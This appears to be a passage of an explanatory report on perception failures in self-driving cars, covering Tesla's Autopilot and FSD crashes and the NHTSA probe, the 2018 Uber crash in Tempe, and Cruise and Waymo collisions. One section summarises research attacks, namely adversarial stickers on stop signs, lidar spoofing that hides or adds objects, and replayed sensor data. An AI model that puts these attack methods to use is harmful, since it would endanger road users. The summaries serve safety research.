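If the system does report the loss, the car can respond, for example by slowing down. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the car in the table could stop within its lidar's range if it slowed to 53 km/h. At 100 km/h it would need about 110 metres to stop, three times the distance at which it could detect a pedestrian.

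Researchers measure how poor data affects perception software by corrupting test images and running the software on them again. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues added noise, blur, and artificial snow, frost and fog to photographs. Standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues tested 24 models against 27 kinds of corruption in camera and lidar data. Camera-only models were easily affected, while models that combined cameras with lidar were more robust.

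Artificial fog differs from real fog, and detection scores don't measure whether a car would have crashed or whether the software gave any sign that its input had become unreliable.

### The crash near Williston, Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, and drove under it, killing the car's driver. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set speed but required the driver to supervise. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway with side roads when the truck, coming the other way, turned left across its path. The car did not slow down before the collision.

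Tesla wrote afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. The car had a radar as well as a camera, but Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that the radar "tunes out" whatever looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid braking for no reason. On this account, no sensor was broken, but the camera image had too little contrast and the software discounted a radar echo that could have made up for it.

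The NTSB's report on the crash (2017) puts less weight on the bright sky. It found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one. As a result, Autopilot didn't slow the car, the collision warning didn't sound and the automatic emergency brake didn't activate. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took a similar view when it closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. Emergency brakes of that period were built to prevent rear-end collisions, and NHTSA did not expect them to handle crossing traffic. A darker trailer might have been easier to detect, but the system would still not have been designed for a truck crossing its path.

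The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation as the probable cause. It said Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at the car's speed.

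Nearly the same crash happened again in March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, where a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had replaced the camera system by then.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. Its more advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), therefore has no other kind of sensor to fall back on when light or dust degrades the image, so the supervising driver is the only backup.

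On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD in use. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, describes this stage as a requirement before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles and counts nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one was injured. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

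NHTSA narrowed the suspected defect between the two stages. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was focusing on the degradation detection system, which Tesla introduced when it began removing radar. This software is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver early enough to take over.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the agency's document closing the first stage of its investigation (2026). Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

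A late warning can be nearly as bad as none. At 100 km/h, a driver who gets one second's notice has 28 metres in which to stop, but braking hard at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres even with an instant reaction.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one, and in March 2026 it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

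It is hard to judge from nine crashes how common the problem is. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported as a result. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far cars drive with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures won't show how many miles were driven in such conditions.

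#### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, is the most detailed public account of the agency's concerns. It defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as dust in the air or a light source that stops the system from classifying objects properly. Ordinary rain and darkness don't necessarily count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

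Several of NHTSA's 24 requests require Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, alert the driver and, where it does so, hand over control. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

Other requests concern the degradation detector, which is itself a classifier that can make mistakes. NHTSA asks how often it raises correct and false alarms, how often it misses a real problem, and where Tesla set the alarm threshold. The agency also asks for details of any changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and of any trade-offs Tesla observed. A higher threshold would normally mean fewer needless warnings but more missed problems.

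In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. Drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, so the change could be justified, but a driver who is looking away from the screen is more likely to notice a sound than a yellow message.

The letter also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects what cameras miss. This is a plausible guess based on the document's title.

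#### Tesla's response

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, Newsday reports. This argument has some force here, because a driver can see fog without the car's help and can take over at any moment.

But the driver can't see what the cameras see. A driver with sunglasses and a sun visor may see the road well while the camera image is mostly white, and FSD may have handled similar glare well on every earlier trip. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. It has also asked Tesla whether 15 public statements suggest that FSD is more capable than it is. One is Musk's reply, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", to a video post saying that FSD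 struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the evidence. Better processing can recover faint differences in the image only if the pixels recorded them.

Musk's case for removing radar is that a poor second sensor can make the combined picture worse. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", but conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. According to Electrek, such radars are now widely available. The Williston crash is some evidence for both claims. The car's radar didn't help because the software treated the echo as a probable false alarm, but an imaging radar that could measure the trailer's height might have resolved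 the doubt.

Much of Tesla's defence is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one response was entirely confidential. Tesla also asked for another submission to be kept secret, saying that it contained details of how FSD performs in reduced visibility and the company's assessment of an incident.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the reduction of false alarms. As of early December 2026, the investigation remained open and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

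### Altered signs

Glare and dust degrade data at random, but an attacker can look for the change that does the most damage. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on self-driving cars, distinguishes attacks that alter the surroundings from attacks that inject a false signal into a sensor. In the first kind, the sensor works properly and records what is there, such as road markings that mislead lane detection, images projected onto signs, or clothing with patterns that make software overlook or mislabel the wearer.

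The best-known example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) computed a sticker pattern that would make a sign classifier output a particular wrong label. People would still recognise the sign immediately. The classifier output the wrong label for every image of the sign in the laboratory and for 84.8% of frames in video from a moving car.

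The experiment tested only a classifier, which received images of signs that had already been located and cropped. A human drove the car that carried the camera, and the car didn't respond to the classifier's output. A complete system must first find the sign in a larger image. Lu, Sibai and colleagues soon tested an early version of the attack on two common detectors and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that both still recognised the altered signs.

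In a later paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a team that included Eykholt designed patterns to make detectors miss the sign altogether. One detector missed a sign covered by a printed poster in more than 85% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. A second detector, for which the poster had not been designed, missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. The second test resembles an attack by someone who doesn't know what software a car uses.

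### False lidar returns

A lidar can register a well-timed pulse from another laser as an echo of its own light. Researchers have used such pulses to add fake objects to the data and to remove real ones. Curran and colleagues report that a capable attacker can do either without affecting the rest of the scene.

In 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that they could make the perception software of Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, detect a nonexistent obstacle close in front of the car in about 75% of attempts. In simulation, the planner responded as it should to a real obstacle, braking a moving car suddenly and keeping a waiting car stopped at a green light.

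Removing an object is more dangerous. Earlier experiments were open to a practical objection because they took place indoors or at very low speeds, where aiming at a small sensor is easy. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) overcame much of this objection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*. They attacked a vehicle driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away, and hid an object from it with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was within its braking distance of about 20 metres. Some newer lidars vary the pattern of their pulses to recognise their own echoes. This makes false returns harder to produce, but the new removal method could work against such lidars too.

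Attackers who get into the car's software can alter sensor data without a laser. Curran and colleagues describe an experiment on Apollo in which altering the data inside the system caused emergency braking or collisions, even when the software combined lidar with cameras. In another experiment, researchers caused accidents by recording sensor data and playing it back later. Replayed data would pass many checks for image quality, because it is a clear recording of a road at an earlier time.

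### Tests on commercial vehicles

Most of these experiments used research software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign attacks on the systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they rarely worked on other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested.

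A likely reason is that many commercial systems remember signs. Once the software has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if later images no longer show it clearly. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed in every image from the moment the sign comes into range. Suppose the attack works 90% of the time and the software gets ten independent looks. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

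0.9¹⁰ = 35%

For an attack that makes a false sign appear, the same memory is a weakness, because one success may be enough. If a false sign fools the software in only 10% of looks, the chance that it does so at least once in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Both figures are only illustrations, because successive images are not independent, but they show why a success rate per frame, such as the 84.8% for the stop sign, is not the chance that a car will run the sign. Wang and colleagues proposed new measures that account for the memory and found that some conclusions of earlier studies no longer held.

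A cruder test got far more public attention. In a video from March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it, and the car drove through it. The car also hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, though it stopped for the dummy in three easier tests. A car with lidar stopped in all six. The demonstration was staged, had few runs and used Autopilot instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). When another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test with FSD, an older Model Y failed to stop, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped.

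Curran and colleagues point out that some studies of deliberate attacks count any wrong label as a success, while others count escaping detection by a popular defence, so their results cannot be compared. Few studies examine whether fooling the software makes the car do something dangerous, and those that do cover a narrow range of situations.

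## Unstable classification: the Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and neither fog nor glare had degraded their data. But the software kept changing her classification, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened, and then delayed braking for one second.

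The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. Herzberg, wearing a dark coat, was crossing from the car's left under street lights, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

### From first detection to impact

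The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances were calculated from the car's recorded speeds and are within about 3 metres of the two distances the investigators give.

| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path | What the planner made of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
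| 5.6 s | 110 m | vehicle | none | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | other | stays still | not in the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | vehicle | stays still | not in the car's path |
| 3.9 s | 76 m | vehicle | along the next lane | will stay beside the car's path |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 74–52 m | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the next lane and staying still | no conflict either way |
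| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | stays still | not in the car's path |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | bicycle | along the next lane | will stay beside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | other | stays still | partly in the car's lane, so steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | bicycle | in the car's lane | sound an alert and slow down gradually |

The radar made the first detection, and all the later labels came from the lidar. (The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier technical document, uses "unknown" instead of "other" for the same category at 1.5 seconds.) The lidar detected Herzberg near its maximum range. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before the impact.

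For the first four seconds, every forecast placed her outside the car's path. The system had no reason to brake for a stationary object two lanes away, or for a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. The car slowed slightly towards the end of this period, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

The forecast error became more dangerous 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified Herzberg as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane. The planner prepared to pass her on the right, but she was walking to the right, into the space the car was about to use. Three tenths of a second later, the car no longer had room to steer around her.

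### How a new label erased her movement

When an object's label changed, Uber's software treated it as a new object and stopped using its past positions to predict its path. The software could then base its prediction only on the goal typical of objects with the new label, if they had one.

The lidar was still measuring her position many times a second, but a tracker needs positions measured some time apart to estimate speed reliably. Suppose, as an invented example, that each measured position can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. Two measurements a tenth of a second apart can then give a sideways speed that is wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. Over a full second, the same errors put the speed off by at most 0.2 metres per second. A tracker that restarts several times in a second may therefore never establish that someone is crossing the road.

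The way the software assigned goals to objects made the problem worse. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software generally predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane, like a vehicle, would follow that lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal, because Uber hadn't included crossing the road there as a possible goal for pedestrians.

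According to the NTSB's final report, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and might have predicted that one would cross, based on the person's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. So the correct label might have saved Herzberg if the system had kept it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, but the final report doesn't support this.

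The changing labels, which most accounts of the crash concentrate on, were certainly a large part of the problem, but they don't explain one stretch of the timeline. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed at "bicycle". In that time Herzberg would have walked about a metre and a half across the road and hardly moved along it, yet the forecast still showed a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on more factors than its timeline includes, so the exact reason is uncertain. It looks as though the goal outweighed the little history the software had collected by then.

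Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, was scathing about both flaws in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), a mailing-list post based on early press coverage. He points out that software that recalculates an object's path from scratch after each relabelling cannot draw the obvious conclusion that the car is on course to hit the object, whatever it is. Ladkin argues that a competent search for hazards should have found this flaw, as well as the missing category for people who cross away from crosswalks.

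### Label changes in other systems

Labels also changed in driving data released by Lyft, another ride-hailing company. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, examined more than 1,100 hours of this data and found that the most probable label changed at least once for 2.1% of road users. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 road users were relabelled from one known type to another. The software labelled one of them, a pedestrian waiting to cross the street right beside the vehicle, as a car.

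Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the labels by taking a majority vote over the last half second, but this corrected only 1–3% of the changes because the wrong labels usually lasted too long. The software's confidence also gave little warning. On average, the top label had a probability of more than 90%, even though some of those labels were about to change.

One proposal is to give the forecasting software the probability of every label instead of only the top one, so that the forecast for an object that might be a car or a pedestrian allows for both. This improved forecasts when the labels were uncertain. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea in simulations where the car's decisions affect what happens next. The design that passed on uncertainty about the labels handled complex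 situations better than the one it was compared with.

Some recent research software still ties an object's history to its label. The tracker in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) extends an object's track only with new detections of the same class, so a pedestrian relabelled as a bicycle would get a new track. On a crowded street, this rule stops the tracker from attaching a cyclist's history to the pedestrian next to them. But forecasting software often isn't prepared for the broken histories that result. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues report in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) that most forecasting models learn from clean, hand-checked histories and are often tested only on these. Their method gives the model the uncertainty of each past position, but it doesn't deal with a track that has already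 switched to another person.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language that engineers can use to check for unstable labels. One of its example rules requires an object to keep its class once it has been classified. In a sample of real data, an object breaks this rule when its label changes from cyclist to pedestrian. But the rule tracks each object by its identity number, and software that treats a relabelled object as new might give it a new number. Every object could then pass the check even if the label for the person on the road changed from vehicle to bicycle and back.

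### The one-second wait

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had classified the object ahead as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s².

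When the system detected an emergency, it held back any braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the second began.

If the hazard was still there afterwards and the car could avoid a collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't avoid one within those limits, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

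Together, these rules meant that the system would hardly ever brake hard in a real emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. A second later, the car would be almost 20 metres closer, and the permitted braking would be even less adequate unless the obstacle had moved away. The system therefore responded most weakly in the most dangerous situations and left the rest of the response to the operator.

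Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. This is a real concern, as Ladkin also points out. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these 25 followed needless braking. The investigators accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in an experimental system, but they objected to combining the delay with a ban on braking that would only soften a crash.

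### How much braking distance was left

A simple calculation shows how late the system was. At a steady 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² from the first instant stops in

19.7² / (2 × 7) = 28 m

which it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. With the jerk limit, the braking builds up over 1.4 seconds. During that time the car covers

19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.3 m

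and slows to 14.8 metres per second. It needs another 15.6 metres to stop at the full 7 m/s², which makes 41 metres in all, or 2.1 seconds of travel.

The table compares several kinds of braking. The last column estimates how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if it had started to brake as soon as the system detected the emergency, when the car was 22 metres away and doing 43 mph. The estimates assume a flat, dry road and no delay in the computer or the brakes. They also assume that the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn, and that Herzberg would have been at the point of impact no matter when the car arrived.

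| Braking | Distance to stop from 44 mph | Travel time at 44 mph | Impact speed if braking starts at 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 41 m | 2.1 s | 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 31 m | 1.6 s | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 m | 1.4 s | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (about the most the car could do) | 21 m | 1.1 s | stops just short |

The impact speed was 39 mph. Under Uber's own limits, the system needed to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact, so it recognised the emergency 0.9 seconds too late. Without the jerk limit, it would still have been 0.2 seconds late. When the system recognised the emergency, only full braking could have stopped the car in time, with little more than a metre to spare before allowing for the brakes' response time.

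The wait then used up 19 of the remaining 22 metres. But removing the wait alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 31 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak for most of the distance. If the jerk limit had also been 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

The system lost more time earlier. When the radar first detected Herzberg, a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, and few passengers would have noticed anything unusual. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, with 48 metres left, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. The system had 3.5 seconds between the first detection and its last chance to stop normally, but none of its forecasts during that time had anyone crossing the road.

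These figures probably understate how much early braking could have helped, since the car only had to slow down enough for Herzberg to get out of the way.

### The operator, and the brakes Uber switched off

Uber's design left emergencies to the operator, who was watching a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The system's alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

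An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. If anything, this figure seems cautious, because it allows 2.1 seconds for a full stop. The car would cover only 21 metres in that time, so a driver could have braked about a second later than the figure assumes and still stopped in time.

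It was also foreseeable that someone in this job would stop paying attention. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable, a problem known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

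Uber had a camera in the car that would have revealed this, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. The second operator's official task was to log unusual events, but having a colleague in the next seat also made it harder for the driver to watch television.

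Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The emergency brake came on 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of the 20, the car avoided her by slowing enough for her to get past, rather than stopping. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo's product. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and a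 standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Ladkin is more forgiving about this decision than about the software. When two safety systems can both operate the brakes, analysing every way they might interact is a huge task. The NTSB did not dispute the technical difficulty, but found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions. The emergency brake Uber had removed would have acted 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised a problem.

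### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by the phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It found that Uber contributed to the crash because it did not adequately assess safety risks, oversee its operators effectively, or take measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

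The NTSB addressed misclassification in a separate finding, not in its statement of probable cause. It found that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's known limitations, including the system's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. On this view, an experimental system will inevitably misclassify people, and its developer has to make sure that nobody dies as a result.

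The board doesn't decide legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of how to model responsibility for AI systems.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a different system:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
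|---|---|---|
| Past positions after a change of label | discarded | kept |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | not a possible goal | a possible goal |
| Response to an emergency | one-second wait | no wait |
| Hard braking if a collision is unavoidable | no | yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and emergency brake | off | on |
| People in the car | one | two, with a camera that checks the driver's attention |
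| Highest test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber solved the problem with the radars by moving its own to another frequency.

The company also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. From there, the car could have stopped with a steady deceleration of about 2.6 m/s².

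This is encouraging but weak evidence. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers knew which situation the software had to handle. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. The correct label alone might have been enough. Uber reported that removing the wait had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

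### Wrong input and design choices

The planner received the wrong object type for Herzberg and wrong information about her movement. The first error was an ordinary misperception. A person walking beside a bicycle at night is difficult to identify, and the classifier got it wrong.

The error about Herzberg's movement is harder to blame on perception. The planner received a stationary object as input, and driving past it was a reasonable response. But the sensors had measured her position repeatedly as she crossed the road. Those measurements showed that she was moving, and the system followed a rule that prevented it from using them. Neither the darkness, the bicycle nor the lidar made that rule necessary.

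Even with equally wrong labels, the software could have predicted the collision if it had kept her past positions and taken into account that an object might cross the road. If the classifier had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, the software might have predicted her path from her speed, as it sometimes could, even under Uber's existing rules. The wrong labels therefore contributed to her death, but they were dangerous largely because Uber had made the forecasts depend so heavily on them.

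Uber had reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, but it did not prepare its software for them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators' training even included motorised dummies that did the same.

Faulty input explains even less of what happened in the last 1.2 seconds. The label was still wrong, but the world model contained a bicycle in the car's path and an imminent collision. A car should brake as hard for a cyclist as for a pedestrian. The system withheld hard braking because its emergency rules required it to, and they would have done so even if it had classified Herzberg correctly at that moment.

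## Wrong conclusions about motion and contact: three robotaxi collisions

A self-driving car can detect an object, label it correctly and still hit it if it misjudges how the object is moving. After a collision, the car also has to work out what it hit and where on the car the impact occurred. Robotaxis made such errors in three incidents in 2023, all with no driver on board to overrule the software. One ran into the back of a bus, two hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart, and another dragged a pedestrian along the street after its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact.

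### The bus with a hidden front section

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out of a bus stop into the car's lane and then slowed down. The collision damaged the car's front fender but injured no one.

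According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the collision, the error could occur only if the car first detected both sections of an articulated vehicle, the vehicle then turned so that its rear section completely hid the front one, and the vehicle then slowed down close to the car within a few seconds.

When the front of the bus disappeared from view, the software predicted that it was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow. The rear section was directly ahead and slowing down. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the front section's predicted motion instead of the rear section's actual motion.

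Both assumptions are sensible. A car that removed every hidden object from its world model would lose track of a child who walked behind a parked van, and the two sections of an articulated bus do move together. But this also means that if the rear section is slowing down, the front section must be slowing down too. The software seems to have used the connection only to predict the rear section's motion from the front section's.

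A simplified version of how trackers work shows why this matters. A tracker typically updates its estimate of an object's speed like this:

new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1, and should be high when measurements are more reliable than forecasts. Suppose the tracker forecasts a bus's speed as 9 metres per second but measures it as 5. With K = 0.8 the new estimate is 5.8, and with K = 0.1 it is 8.6. If the bus is hidden, the tracker has no measurement, so the estimate stays at 9 however hard the bus brakes. Cruise's software could measure the rear section of the bus, but it based its forecast for the rear on the front section, which it couldn't measure.

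In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded its record of a pedestrian's past movement whenever it reclassified her. Cruise's software made almost the opposite mistake by relying on an old forecast even after new measurements contradicted it.

Even a short delay in braking matters at city speeds. A car doing 20 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 6.7 metres. If it starts braking 0.2 seconds too late to stop behind a stationary bus, it hits the bus at about 10 mph. (The starting speed and braking rate are only an example.)

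Cruise reported that its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. In its simulations, such collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The company had introduced the error in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. It installed a corrected version on all its cars two days after the collision and recalled the old software, which had been running on 300 vehicles.

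### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later.

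Both collisions happened at low relative speeds. Neither car was carrying passengers, and the collisions caused only minor damage and no injuries, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. A towed vehicle may be at an angle during a turn, but it usually swings back into line behind the vehicle in front. This pickup stayed at an angle because it was being towed backwards and its front wheels, which were now at the rear, pointed to one side.

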